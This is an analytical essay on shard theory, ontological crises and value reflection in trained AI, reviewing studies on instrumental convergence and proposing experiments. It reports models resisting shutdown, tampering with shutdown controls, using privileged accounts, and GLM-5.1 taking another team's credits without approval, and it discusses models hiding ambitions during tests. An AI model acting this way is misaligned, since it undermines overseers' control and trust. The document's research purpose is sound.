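Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model whose developers have released copies from many points in its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of answers in which one was preferable. Finally, it underwent reinforcement learning in which a program checked whether it had correctly answered problems in areas such as mathematics and coding.

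The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 scenarios from a 2025 benchmark called InstrumentalEval, which covers evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deception. In one scenario, the model is organising a climate conference, learns that influential sceptics plan to attend, and has to describe its plans, including any steps that people might not notice. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.5 or higher as instrumental behaviour.

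| Point in training | Answers counted as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 may be partly noise, because the copies tested just before and after scored 34.2 and 38.2 per cent. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak, against 88 per cent for the final model. The decline is better supported, because the rate also fell in a larger model of the same family, from 35.5 per cent after imitation to 22.4 per cent at the end, although the researchers didn't test copies in between.

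A limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per answer may have contributed to the decline. If the later copies reasoned for longer, some could have reached the limit before proposing anything objectionable.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics and code give a model little direct reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. Most of these tasks don't involve gathering resources, so that behavior receives almost no credit. The result implies less about AIs trained to run businesses or manage long projects, because resources help much more often in that work.

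Training on mathematics could still reinforce a drive for influence, however. Ngo and colleagues describe a model that understands its situation and answers well because high reward makes people more likely to trust it and deploy copies of it. Reward would then strengthen the goals that led it to behave well. Such a model would also have reason to hide its ambitions during a test. Alparslan and colleagues can't tell whether their final model reasons less about gaining influence or only expresses that reasoning less often.

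### Taking power only when it is useful

Actions are better evidence than written answers, but they also need careful interpretation. In 2025, some models working on simple mathematics problems sabotaged attempts to shut them down. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that a later analysis found that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording could explain much of this. A model told to finish a set of problems may resist shutdown because it treats finishing as the priority, even if it has no drive to survive.

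Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed tests to separate such explanations. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service was about to run short of credits. The model could cut its usage, request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts involved tampering with the controls that would shut down the model's machine or using an account with higher privileges. Each task had eight versions, and each model did every version three times, for 1,680 runs in total.

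The models took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The table gives the number of shortcuts in five of the versions, each with 210 runs. The researchers reported some of these results as differences between versions, so those counts are calculated from the differences.

| Version | Runs with a shortcut (of 210) |
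|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Vague rules, official route open | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

Calling the task critical did not change how often the models took shortcuts. That depended most on whether they could succeed without one. The researchers judged that 83 of the 86 cases were attempts to complete the task, and in 74 of those the model had tried the official route first. When the official route was blocked in the cloud task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and described this as protecting the service, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

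These results are good evidence that some models will take resources or resist controls to finish a task. They don't show that reinforcement learning causes this, because the researchers had no copies of the models from before that training to compare them with.

It is much harder to show that a model wants power as an end. *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent subgoals* discusses how an observer can infer an agent's ends from the smaller goals it pursues. A woman who buys flour, eggs and candles is probably making a birthday cake, but if she only withdraws cash, she could be planning almost anything. Seeking resources serves so many ends that an observer can learn little from it about which one an agent has, including whether the agent wants the resources for their own sake.

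The version with a permitted but useless shortcut comes closest to testing this. A model that wanted credits or higher privileges for their own sake would have had a reason to take them, since they were allowed and available, but the models almost never did. This suggests that they had no such drive strong enough to affect these tasks. The other tests discussed here also don't show that a model wanted power for its own sake.

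A weak drive could have gone undetected, because the shortcut took extra steps and the amounts were small. A few hundred credits in a short office task may also fail to activate a drive that larger opportunities would activate. There is even less evidence about a drive for knowledge, since neither benchmark gave a model the chance to learn something its task didn't require.

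## What happens to context-bound values when the world model changes?

An agent keeps learning even without a drive for knowledge, and what it learns can change the concepts its values depend on. Mature shards respond to concepts in the world model, such as juice or diamonds, so a shard can have nothing left to respond to when the agent revises the concept.

Learning can split a concept, as when a collector who loves jade learns that the name covers two minerals. It can merge two concepts, as when a stargazer who prefers the evening star to the morning star learns that both are Venus. It can eliminate a concept, as when a woman who leaves out milk for the house spirit stops believing in spirits. In each case the old value doesn't determine what the person should want now.

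In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a world model contains. De Blanc imagined an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them. The agent then has to work out what its goal means before it can plan.

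One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of what the agent observes, since its senses stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and the agent may manipulate a signal that only stands in for those effects. The simplest shards are safe from the crisis in the same way. A reflex that turns a baby towards a patch of colour would survive any change in the baby's world model, but it would never lead the child to look in the fridge for something out of sight.

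### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc used a tiny artificial world to test a way of translating goals. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, where it can step left or right. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five places.

The method looks for the translation between the two models that best lets each substitute for the other. It translates a place in the new corridor into the old one, uses the old model to predict what a step to the right would do, and translates the result back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and both models should predict the same observations. De Blanc's program added up the mismatches and kept making small changes to the translation that reduced the total.

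In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle place with the old second and third with a probability of about one-half each. The agent should therefore still walk to the right end, as most people would expect.

The same translation is less convincing for other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the old third place, which was two steps from the left end and one step from the right. Those descriptions now pick out different places, the middle and the fourth respectively. The translation gives the fourth place a value of 1 and the middle about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth even if it had always thought of its goal as standing two steps from the left end.

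De Blanc considered the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also starts from an ontology that programmers understand, but nobody writes down a trained network's concepts.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the goal of making diamonds because diamond seems to have a precise definition: carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. But an AI that treated carbon atoms as basic and later discovered nuclear physics would learn that some have an extra neutron, and would have to decide whether those count. Turner's diamond shard is less exposed to this problem because it never relied on a definition, much as a person can love diamonds without having a view on neutrons. The shard responds more strongly the more clearly something activates the AI's concept of a diamond, so it favours typical diamonds.

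### Where is an AI that runs on a server farm?

Turner was less sure about values that refer to the agent itself. At the end of his diamond story, he considered an AI that believes it is a robot and then realises that it runs across a server farm. He wondered whether its subshard that favours being near diamonds would still activate properly.

While the AI thought it was a robot, being near a diamond meant having its body close to one. Once it knows about the servers, "near" could mean several things. Turner didn't list them, but the table gives some possibilities.

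| What "near me" comes to mean | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Close to the robot body | Keep walking the robot up to diamonds |
| Close to the computers that run it | Ship diamonds to the server farm, or move its computation to servers beside a vault |
| In view of its cameras | Put cameras in vaults and leave the diamonds where they are |
| Within reach of machines it controls | Take over mines, cranes and lorries |
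| Close to it in a scene it is modelling | Simulate a room full of diamonds |
| Nothing | Stop trying to be near diamonds |

Turner's AI would have a reason to reject the simulated room, because its shards favor real diamonds and the room would provide none. However, one commenter on his story worried that an AI trained mainly in simulation might never learn to value real diamonds.

The AI's training somewhat supports the first meaning. Whenever the AI was rewarded, the robot was close to a diamond and the servers usually weren't, so reward never strengthened a habit of bringing diamonds to servers. Another commenter thought the AI would need a concept of itself, or at least of the body it controls, even to approach a diamond. Turner, who comments there as TurnTrout, replied that it might need only a representation of the space nearby. If so, learning about the servers might change very little,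 because the same representation would still become active when the robot's cameras show a diamond a metre away.

This would protect the value while the robot moves around a room. It would help less when the AI plans years ahead or considers rewriting itself, because it must then describe what it wants without a diamond in view. Several descriptions may seem equally faithful to the value, much as Soares's bombing example allows more than one consistent repair. Other shards can influence which one the AI chooses. For example, a shard for power would favour the description that has the AI taking over mines.

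An AI's concept of a diamond may be less likely than its concept of nearness to change in ways that people don't foresee. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* predicts that an AI's concepts will partly match human ones where they serve only to predict the natural world, as the concept of an electron does, but will match less and less as they come to concern possible actions. Nearness partly concerns possible actions, because what counts as near depends in part on what an agent can reach or do.

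Some values people want AIs to have also depend on the agent's idea of itself. If an AI that keeps its promises learned that it runs as thousands of copies, it would have to decide whether a promise made by one copy binds the others. Turner expected more thinking to resolve the server farm question, but a commenter considered it one of the hardest on his list.

### Many ontologies at once

Pope doubts that a learned agent has a single ontology to lose. He thinks that people and AIs have a range of ontologies, just as they have a range of versions of each value, and use whichever seems appropriate at the time. For example, a student who learns quantum mechanics still believes in tables, but gains another way of thinking that she uses mainly in the laboratory.

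Pope expected agents' existing shards to adapt as their ontologies grow, because that growth happens gradually throughout learning. He used this to explain why people don't seem to suffer much from ontological crises. Evolution could not have prepared people for quantum mechanics, so he thought an ordinary feature of learning was a better explanation than a special mechanism for handling crises.

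De Blanc had recommended finding out how people reinterpret their values, and also imagined an agent that considers many ontologies. Programmers would state this agent's goal in one ontology, and a procedure would translate it into all the others before they turned the agent on. Pope's agent has no separate translation step, because its shards learn to work with each new way of thinking as it develops.

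On this view, Turner's AI could think of itself as a robot when it crosses a room and as a program on many servers when it schedules a backup. Its subshard for being near diamonds would still work when it thinks of itself as a robot.

Pope's answer is persuasive for quantum mechanics, which leaves tables and friends much as they were, but less so when an agent discovers that one of its concepts never referred to anything. The woman who no longer believes in the house spirit can't keep believing in it only in the kitchen. Some changes are also sudden. Turner was asking about jumps in the AI's understanding of itself, and the AI might learn about the servers from a single document.

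Holding several ontologies also makes the agent's values depend on which one it uses during reflection. If redesigning itself leads the AI to think in terms of servers, its subshard for being near diamonds may be inactive. The values handshake could then leave that subshard out, even though it would have become active again as soon as the robot entered a room with a diamond.

### Can reward hold a concept in place?

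Turner also expected the concept of a diamond to last because it already guides the AI to reward, so each reward strengthens it again and does little to strengthen other concepts that might replace it in the AI's decisions. These include the more advanced concepts that the AI in his story keeps forming as it learns to predict its observations, some of them "alien" ones that people might not recognise.

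As an invented example, suppose the diamond concept leads the AI to the right place in 95 of 100 mazes. A rival concept that works in all 100 has an advantage in only five. In the other 95, the AI succeeds by using the diamond concept it already has, and credit assignment strengthens that concept.

Keeping a concept in use doesn't guarantee that it was the right concept. A commenter suggested that the AI might have a concept covering both diamonds and fakes good enough to fool most people. The commenter thought this could be at least as natural as the concept of a real diamond, since both kinds of stone end up in similar jewellery. A reward for approaching a real diamond could strengthen either concept, but a mistaken reward for approaching a fake would favour the broader one. The AI may still want both stones after it learns to tell them apart. Turner expected a shard based on the broader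 concept to be fairly weak, because many rewards would have little to do with fooling anyone.

Another commenter expected the AI to have a huge number of shards, each based on a slightly different concept of a diamond. For example, the AI might prefer cut stones to plain slabs because the people rewarding it did. If learning then split the concept, different shards might attach to different parts of it. Turner thought this variety was good because it raised the chance that some shard would match what the trainers intended. The commenter who had raised the problem of fakes replied that imperfect versions of a concept tend to fail together. If all the shards formed around stones that merely looked right to the trainers, having many shards would not help much.

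In another comment on Turner's story, a reader questioned whether reward preserves concepts at all. The reader found the idea plausible but thought the AI's own wish to keep its diamond concept might be the only thing stopping ever more alien and effective concepts from replacing it. Turner agreed that this was possible.

This concession matters because the AI can have such a wish only once it understands something about its own learning, and the concept may have changed by then. Even an AI that understood the danger would have reasons to adopt better concepts. A prospector who learns geology stops looking for things that glitter and starts looking for kimberlite, the rock in which diamonds often occur. She finds more diamonds, so her love of diamonds gave her a good reason to learn the new concept. The danger is that she might eventually value kimberlite for itself. To avoid this, she has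 to plan with the new concept while still judging her success by the old one.

Some research suggests that training is more orderly than it would be if networks constantly replaced their concepts. Turner cited experiments in which neural networks of different designs learned to classify the same examples in a similar order. Stronger networks first learned the examples that weaker ones learned, then learned others. This makes it more plausible that experiments on small networks could reveal how early concepts form in large ones. But these results don't show that the early concepts survive, because a network can keep classifying an example correctly while changing how it does so.

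### Does a value keep its meaning at a higher level?

The prospector's problem is close to one that Ruthenis and Ngo discussed in the comments on *Value systematization*. Ruthenis thought that agents model the world at several levels, such as people, social groups and countries, and translate their values upwards when they plan at a higher level. The value of a high-level state is then the expected value of the details it might contain:

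*u*′(*H*) = E[*u*(*L*) | *H*]

In the case of the politician with two friends, *H* might be a strong economy, and *L* whether Alice and Bob have good jobs. Suppose Alice's chance of a good job is 90 per cent in a strong economy and 60 per cent in a weak one, while Bob's chances are 70 and 40 per cent. If the politician cares only about these two friends and counts each good job as 1 unit, a strong economy is worth 1.6 units to her and a weak one 1.0. That difference of 0.6 is her only reason to care about the economy, and she would lose it if both friends moved abroad and the economy no longer affected them.

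Higher levels of the world model have fewer variables, so several values can translate into the same higher-level value. Liking Alice and liking Bob might both become liking people. This can look like value systematization, but Ruthenis thinks the higher-level value should remain a proxy.

Ngo agreed that this would be true of an agent with a perfect world model. But he thought that a new abstraction often changes how real agents understand lower-level concepts, as Darwin's theory changed the idea of fitness. After Darwin, someone who wanted every creature to keep its proper place in nature would have had to ask what, if anything, a proper place was.

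Ruthenis replied that Ngo was treating two processes as one. In an ontological crisis, the agent revises its model of what it values, whereas in translation it keeps that model and relates it to a larger one. Ngo objected that people's feelings about their friends often change when they come to identify with a political group. Ruthenis conceded that people are messy and switched to an example about gears.

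Suppose an engineer wants a certain gear to turn once a minute and already understands the gear perfectly well. Ruthenis saw no reason why studying the rest of the machine and learning what the gear does in it should change what the engineer wants.

Ngo suggested several reasons. As the gear wears down, the engineer might have to decide what counts as the same gear. If he learned about relativity, he would find that the gear's speed depends on the observer's frame of reference. Or he might realise that he had really cared about the gear that drives the piston and had been watching the wrong one.

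Ruthenis counted the first two cases as ontological crises and the last as a simple mistake. If you are about to send a friend money and notice you have a stranger's account number, you correct the number, but you still want your friend to get the money.

Ngo then changed the example so that the engineer made no mistake. The engineer had cared about this particular gear, which did drive the piston, but came to care about whichever gear drives the piston and wouldn't mind if someone swapped in a copy. The new value might also be simpler. If the gear repaired itself by constantly replacing its atoms, it could be hard to say where "this gear" ended and another began, but easy to say which gear drove the piston. Ruthenis answered that the engineer had only learned more about a value he already had. Before anyone mentioned a swap, the engineer's best guess was that he valued this gear, and the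 new question changed his guess.

This answer is hard to refute, but it risks making value change impossible by definition. Whenever someone reaches a new conclusion about what she values, one could say she had valued it all along. A shard that has only responded to one gear may have no settled response to a swap until the question comes up, and in that case there is no hidden answer to discover. Pope holds the same view about values in general.

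The difference between valuing a particular individual and valuing whatever fills its role matters more for people than for gears. An AI that cares about a particular patient might come to care about whoever is in her bed. It would still look after her well, but it would no longer object to replacing her with someone else.

Ngo accepted that agents can also adopt abstract strategies merely as a means to an end, and Ruthenis accepted that ontological crises raise difficult problems. They disagreed mainly about which process matters more. Since every trained agent has an incomplete world model, some of its values will probably change in the way Ngo describes. But Ruthenis is right that seeing how something fits into a larger pattern doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to stop caring about it.

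### Alice, Bob and the other 98

We could test whether the politician's concern for a larger group is still a proxy by offering her a policy that helps the group but harms her friends. Suppose her friends Alice and Bob live in a town of 100 people. The policy would give each of the other 98 residents 1 unit of benefit and take 2 units each from Alice and Bob. The town would gain 98 − 4 = 94 units overall, but the two people she originally cared about would lose 4 in total.

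She has to know who would lose. If she knows only the total, she might reasonably expect an average gain of 0.94 units per resident, or 1.88 for her two friends together. She would then accept the policy even if she still cared only about Alice and Bob. Once she learns that they would lose, she should reject it. If she still accepts it for the sake of the town's gain, her value has changed, because the town is no longer just a proxy for her friends.

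This conclusion assumes that she started with no concern for the other residents. If she had always cared about them a little, she could accept the policy without any change in her values. Suppose she gives each friend *w* times as much weight as a stranger. The policy is then worth 98 − 4*w* to her, which is positive if *w* is below 24.5, so she could value Alice 20 times as much as a stranger and still vote for it. To tell whether her values changed, someone would need to know how she answered the same question before she began to think about whole towns.

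If her answer has changed, reminding her why she took up politics may help explain why. If she had forgotten that the town was a means of helping Alice and Bob, the reminder might lead her to reject the policy. But she might remember this and reply that her friends had only ever mattered to her as people, like the other 98. Ngo could describe this as a new abstraction changing what her old value meant, while Ruthenis could say that she had found out what that value was.

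## What observations would tell the accounts apart?

Ngo and Ruthenis could agree about how the politician votes and still disagree about whether her values have changed. To make progress, researchers need situations where the accounts of reflection predict different observations, but shard theory offers little help in finding them. One alignment researcher who summarised its claims struggled to find predictions about trained networks that were both falsifiable and not obvious. Turner himself has said that calling it a "theory" may have been a mistake.

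Another reader suspected that an agent with many shards would behave just like one in which a single neural network evaluated every option, since such networks often learn to respond to context. That may be true of everyday behaviour, but the accounts differ on what an agent will value after it reflects, and experimenters could test this even without a precise definition of a shard.

### What each account predicts

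Suppose developers train a model to run a simulated hotel. It learns to tell guests the truth at the front desk, save money in the storeroom, keep guests comfortable, keep the building quiet at night and look after the garden. When it reflects, it might reach a compromise among these values, as Pope and Turner expect. It might instead adopt a principle, such as maximising guests' satisfaction, or a drive to control more of the hotel's money and systems might override its other values.

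| What to observe | Negotiated continuity | Takeover by a principle | Takeover by an instrumental drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old contexts | Nearly the same choices, but values spoil one another's results less often | Nearly the same choices, except where the principle and an old value disagree | The usual choices, plus gathering more resources than the task needs |
| New contexts | Compromises that roughly reflect the old influences | Whatever the principle recommends, even against a strong old value | Gathering resources, even when no other value needs them |
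| Weak values | Keep a small share if they are active during reflection | Last only where the principle recommends the same thing | Last only where they cost the drive little |
| Order of reflection | Different orders lead to similar mixtures | Different orders can lead to different principles | Different orders lead to the same drive |
| Internal circuits | The old circuits still determine choices | One new circuit determines choices that several old ones used to | A circuit that existed before reflection comes to influence nearly every choice |

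All three accounts predict mostly unchanged behaviour in old contexts, so observations there are the least informative. Varying the order of reflection would distinguish the accounts better. If the model can foresee where a line of thought leads, its values can make it postpone a conflict that it would settle badly, so order should matter little. A search for principles can end in more than one place, as with Ruthenis's woman who both likes and fears spiders. A drive for resources should come to dominate from almost any starting point, since resources help with nearly everything.

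The accounts' predictions overlap most for weak values. Turner once tentatively suggested that if a few subshards controlled most situations, fewer would be active in the values handshake and the final utility function would have fewer terms. The loss of the garden value alone would therefore not count against his account.

### A before-and-after experiment

An experiment on the hotel model could go as follows.

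1. Train each value in its own part of the hotel, aiming for influences of 40 per cent for truth, 25 for thrift, 20 for comfort, 10 for quiet and 5 for the garden.
2. Offer the model pairs of plans that trade these values against one another, and estimate each value's influence from its choices.
3. Make identical copies. Have some reflect on their values while others spend just as long on an unrelated task.
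4. Show the reflecting copies where their choices conflict, and suggest the satisfaction principle. Include cases where it disagrees with an old value, such as a guest who would be happier with a lie. Give different copies the cases in different orders.
5. Measure the influences again in familiar situations and in new ones, such as a flood, then repeat the measurement later.

Researchers can plant at least a single preference of known strength in a model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, and the model's later choices closely matched those levels. Planting five values, each tied to a context, would be harder because training one may change the others.

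For the second step, let *x* and *y* be the scores of two plans on each value, on a scale from 0 (worst available) to 1 (best available). The experimenters look for the weights *w* that best predict the model's choices from the weighted difference between the plans:

*w*₁(*x*₁ − *y*₁) + … + *w*₅(*x*₅ − *y*₅)

If all the weights are positive, a value's influence is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. *JudgeProfile* (2026) uses a similar approach for language models that judge answers. Its fitted weights indicate, for example, that Gemma-4-31B's judgments depend more on whether an answer follows instructions than on whether it is correct, while Gemma-3-27B's depend more on empathy than on correctness. Because shards respond to context, the hotel experiment would need separate weights for the front desk, the garden and long-term planning.

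Lucassen and colleagues devised a useful way to prompt reflection. They asked models to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion and looked for circular preferences. They then showed each model one of its circles and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the circle. In the hotel case, the experimenters could similarly show the model that it told one guest about the building work next door but hid it from another.

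Prompting a model to reflect doesn't change its weights, so its conclusions may stop affecting its behavior once they are no longer in its context. To produce a lasting change, experimenters would have to train the model on its reflection and decide what to reward. Rewarding a particular conclusion would just train a new value. They could instead reward the model for correctly predicting its own later choices, which resembles how reflection begins in Turner's diamond story. But simple values make choices easier to predict, so this reward could itself push the model towards a single principle. The experimenters should therefore try several rewards and compare the results.

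### Measuring the change

A simple measure of change is half the sum of the absolute differences between each influence before and after:

*M* = ½ Σ |after − before|

The factor of one half is there because points only move from one value to another. The table shows four possible results, with the satisfaction principle included from the start.

| Result | Truth | Thrift | Comfort | Quiet | Garden | Principle | Points moved |
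|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reflection | 40 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Small shift | 38 | 26 | 21 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| One old value dominates | 88 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 48 |
| Weakest value disappears | 42 | 26 | 21 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Principle dominates | 16 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 60 | 60 |

A 2-point shift isn't meaningful if copies that did an unrelated task also moved by 2 or 3 points, but a 48-point shift is hard to dismiss. A defender of the continuity claim could still point out that truth was a trained value too. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how far the other values can weaken before the result no longer counts as continuity.

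The total can also be small when a value is lost completely. The garden value started with only 5 points of influence, so only 5 points move when it disappears. The experimenters should therefore also report the fraction of its original influence that each value retains.

Leaving out the principle would be a worse mistake. In the last row, the five old values share 40 points in the same proportions as before. If the experimenters rescaled them to total 100, they would get 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 again and conclude that nothing had changed, although the principle now had more influence than all five values together. They could miss a drive for resources in the same way.

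To look for such a drive, the experimenters could also train a second model with the influences reversed: 5, 10, 20, 25 and 40. By the same formula, the two models are 50 points apart before reflection. If a drive for resources takes 80 per cent of the influence in each model during reflection, and the old values share the rest in their original proportions, the distance falls to 10. If the models' values negotiate instead, the distance should stay much larger.

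### Why the outcome doesn't settle the mechanism

Bargaining could also produce the result in which truth ends up with 88 per cent, even though it looks like a takeover. When two shards divided ten units under the plain-sum rule, one got only a quarter of a unit, and a very weak shard might get nothing.

A model that follows a principle can also act as it would have under its old values. Suppose the satisfaction principle favours a lie in only 5 per cent of conversations at the front desk. A test with 20 randomly chosen conversations would include none of these about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰), and the model would then seem as honest as before. The experimenters therefore have to deliberately write cases where the principle and the old values conflict.

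A model's accuracy can improve even as its weights become less similar to the target weights. In one test in *JudgeProfile*, a prompt gave the small model Qwen3.5-4B a list of six attributes to use in judging answers. Its accuracy rose from 63.8 to 66.8 per cent, but the similarity between its weights and the target weights fell from 58.9 to 54.2 per cent.

Experimenters could test for bargaining by changing what a value would get without an agreement. If some shards negotiate, as Udell and Noosphere89 suggest in an Alignment Forum entry on shard theory, a shard with a better fallback should get a better deal. The experimenters could set the garden's sprinklers to run every night unless the model cancels them, without training the garden value any further. If the model then gives the garden more attention and money in other decisions, that would be some evidence of bargaining. If the model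 instead follows a principle chosen for its simplicity, the sprinklers should not affect those decisions. But models may favour whatever is already happening, so some copies should get a default that serves none of the five values.

Researchers could go further by intervening on circuits. If they found a circuit that makes the hotel model tell the truth, they could suppress it after the model has reflected. If the model still values truth for its own sake, it should become less honest in general. If honesty has become a tactic for pleasing guests, the model should stay honest wherever honesty pleases them.

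A more direct test of the continuity claim is to suppress the circuit only while the model reflects, then restore it. On the shard account, the honesty shard helps steer reflection, so without it the model should be more likely to accept a principle that permits lies. If the model reaches the same conclusions with and without the circuit, the honesty shard did not steer them. Researchers would also need to suppress unrelated circuits of similar size, because any damage might make the model reason badly. They would also have to check that no backup circuit had taken over.

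### What could mislead the experimenters

The most obvious danger is measuring what a model says about its values instead of what it does. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics. A language model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the ones that show in its decisions in concrete cases. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) has a model rate whether advice to a user should encourage each of ten values, then reply to the user immediately, then reply again after reasoning in four steps, and compares the three results. The same comparison in the hotel experiment could show whether reflection had changed the model's stated values, its quick decisions or only its considered ones.

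This problem especially affects experiments in which models rewrite their own instructions. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, found that honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred through many rounds of rewriting, but measured only the text of the instructions. The coding agents in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) made their value statements longer and more task-specific when they could revise them. An agent could write a long list of values and still follow one simple rule, so these revisions don't rule out systematization, even though they look like its opposite.

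A language model has also read a great deal of human moral argument. Whether it gives up a rule for a general principle or carefully balances all five values, it may be imitating a kind of essay it has read. To test this, the experimenters could describe the planted values to a copy of the model that lacks them and ask what someone who held them would conclude. If the copy's prediction matches the trained model's conclusions, imitation is enough to explain them.

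Researchers could also plant values that nobody moralises about, such as a preference for folding towels into thirds. Small game-playing agents that have never read any text would avoid the problem altogether, but they may be unable to reflect in any interesting sense.

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the reflection it is meant to start. Lucassen and colleagues asked about circular preferences in six ways, using three phrasings that each had one version asking whether to keep the circle and another asking whether to remove it. Elsewhere, they needed a prompt to make a model reconsider its approach to a problem. Several candidates passed all their checks but gave significantly different results, so they chose one arbitrarily. *Mind the Gap* (2026) is also about how the method of asking affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences.

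For the choices themselves, the experimenters could follow Stroganov, who had a model compare each pair of answers in both orders and counted a preference only when it picked the same answer both times.

According to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), just asking people to reflect on their values can change the priorities they report, though not necessarily for long. The model's values might likewise look different for an hour because the discussion had drawn attention to some of them, so the experiment includes a later measurement.

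The hardest problem is that nobody has a general procedure for finding shards. In the hotel case, researchers at least know which values they trained into the model and where, so they can compare its internal activity at the front desk before and after that training. But if they call a circuit the honesty shard only because suppressing it makes the model lie, they can't then cite the lies as evidence that shards control behaviour. They would have to identify the circuit in one set of situations and test its effects in another. Even then, the circuit might serve several values, or a value might depend on many circuits.

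### Proposed experiments

Grietzer's proposal, which grew out of the ketamine example, is much simpler to set up. An agent in a simple game earns rewards for jumping high. Once it has learned to jump, the trainers introduce items that raise or lower its jumps, so that it can learn what such changes do. They then add green potions, which lower its jumps but multiply its reward by enough to increase it overall. Grietzer also suggested red potions, which raise its jumps but reduce its reward overall. The numbers in the table are invented.

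| Potion | Jump height | Reward per unit of height | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Green | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Red | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

An agent that values high jumps should prefer red potions to no potion, and no potion to green ones, while an agent that pursues reward should have the opposite preferences. Grietzer weakly expected the agent to try green potions and then avoid them, even though drinking them had earned it more reward. But as with the ketamine, the habit of drinking them could grow faster than the agent learns of the harm, so the trainers should record how many green potions it drinks before it starts to avoid them, if it ever does.

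The order of the potions could also matter. With enough red potions, training should eventually remove the agent's habit of drinking them, and Grietzer wondered whether that training would also lead the agent to form a concept of reward. If so, an agent that encountered red potions first might later respond to green ones more like a reward maximiser. This game would test whether a trained value can protect itself without sophisticated reflection, but not whether it could resist a principle.

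Chan suggested looking for shards inside small agents that had learned goals their trainers did not intend. In a standard example, an agent trains on game levels where the coin is always at the far right. Researchers then move the coin to see whether the agent learned to seek the coin or to go right. If the agent has a shard for each goal, researchers should be able to weaken one and leave the other intact.

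Chan also wanted tests of shard theorists' claims that the values an agent ends up with depend heavily on the order of its experiences and fairly little on the design of its network. Researchers could train networks of different designs on the same tasks in the same order, then change the order and compare the results.

An experiment on the order of reflection would need many copies of each hotel model, because chance alone can produce different mechanisms. Chan trained four small networks on the same addition task, changing only their random starting points. The networks came to rely on different sets and numbers of frequencies (the periodic patterns they used to add). Two hotel models that reach different conclusions are therefore little evidence about the effect of order unless copies with the same order usually agree.

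*AISC Project Benchmarks for Stable Reflectivity* (Thibodeau, 2023) proposes testing some of the abilities an agent would need to guard its values. The project, part of a research agenda that Pope started, would test whether a model can tell its current values from its future ones, predict how an event might change its values, and judge whether the change would be desirable. The plan was to write about 300 examples for each task. In one example, a home robot starts to put obedience above ethics after a software update, and the model should recognise this as value drift.

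A model that fails such tests probably can't foresee threats to its values, but one that passes might only have learned what developers like to hear, so Thibodeau considered also measuring the model's internals.

### What should change each side's mind

Defenders of the continuity claim accept that an agent can lose a value that is inactive or whose loss it does not foresee. If a model loses a value in an experiment, they could easily explain the result afterwards by saying that one of these exceptions applied. Before the model reaches a conclusion, the experimenters should therefore record which values are active while it reflects and what effects it predicts each change will have.

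A model whose honesty is active may correctly predict that the satisfaction principle will lead it to lie. If such models regularly adopt the principle without limits, the defenders should give up the premise that active values protect themselves. If suppressing honesty during reflection doesn't change the result, they should also doubt that trained values steer reflection.

Ngo's account can also fit different results, because he expects agents to balance simplicity against conservatism, so a model that keeps its old values could just be very conservative. The experimenters could give different copies of the model principles that vary in simplicity but contradict the same number of its past choices. They could then keep simplicity the same and vary the number of past choices contradicted. Ngo should expect principles to gain more influence if they are simpler, and less if they contradict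 more past choices. If simplicity makes no detectable difference even after long reflection, he should worry less about systematization.

If the two models with reversed influences stay nearly 50 points apart, even though both earned many rewards by gathering resources, those who expect a drive for power or knowledge to take over should become less confident. They should become even less confident if neither model takes money or permissions that serve none of its other values. If the gap falls to 10 points because the same drive dominates both models, Turner should accept that the other shards' resistance was not enough to prevent this.

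Critics could fairly object that a reassuring result came from a model that hardly reflects, so the experimenters should repeat the test on more capable models and give them more time to think. If influence shifted by 2 points more than in the control copies, then by 6 and then by 15 as the models improved, critics would have good reason to expect a larger shift in the next model, even though most of the influence had stayed as it was after training.

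## What have experiments on trained networks shown?

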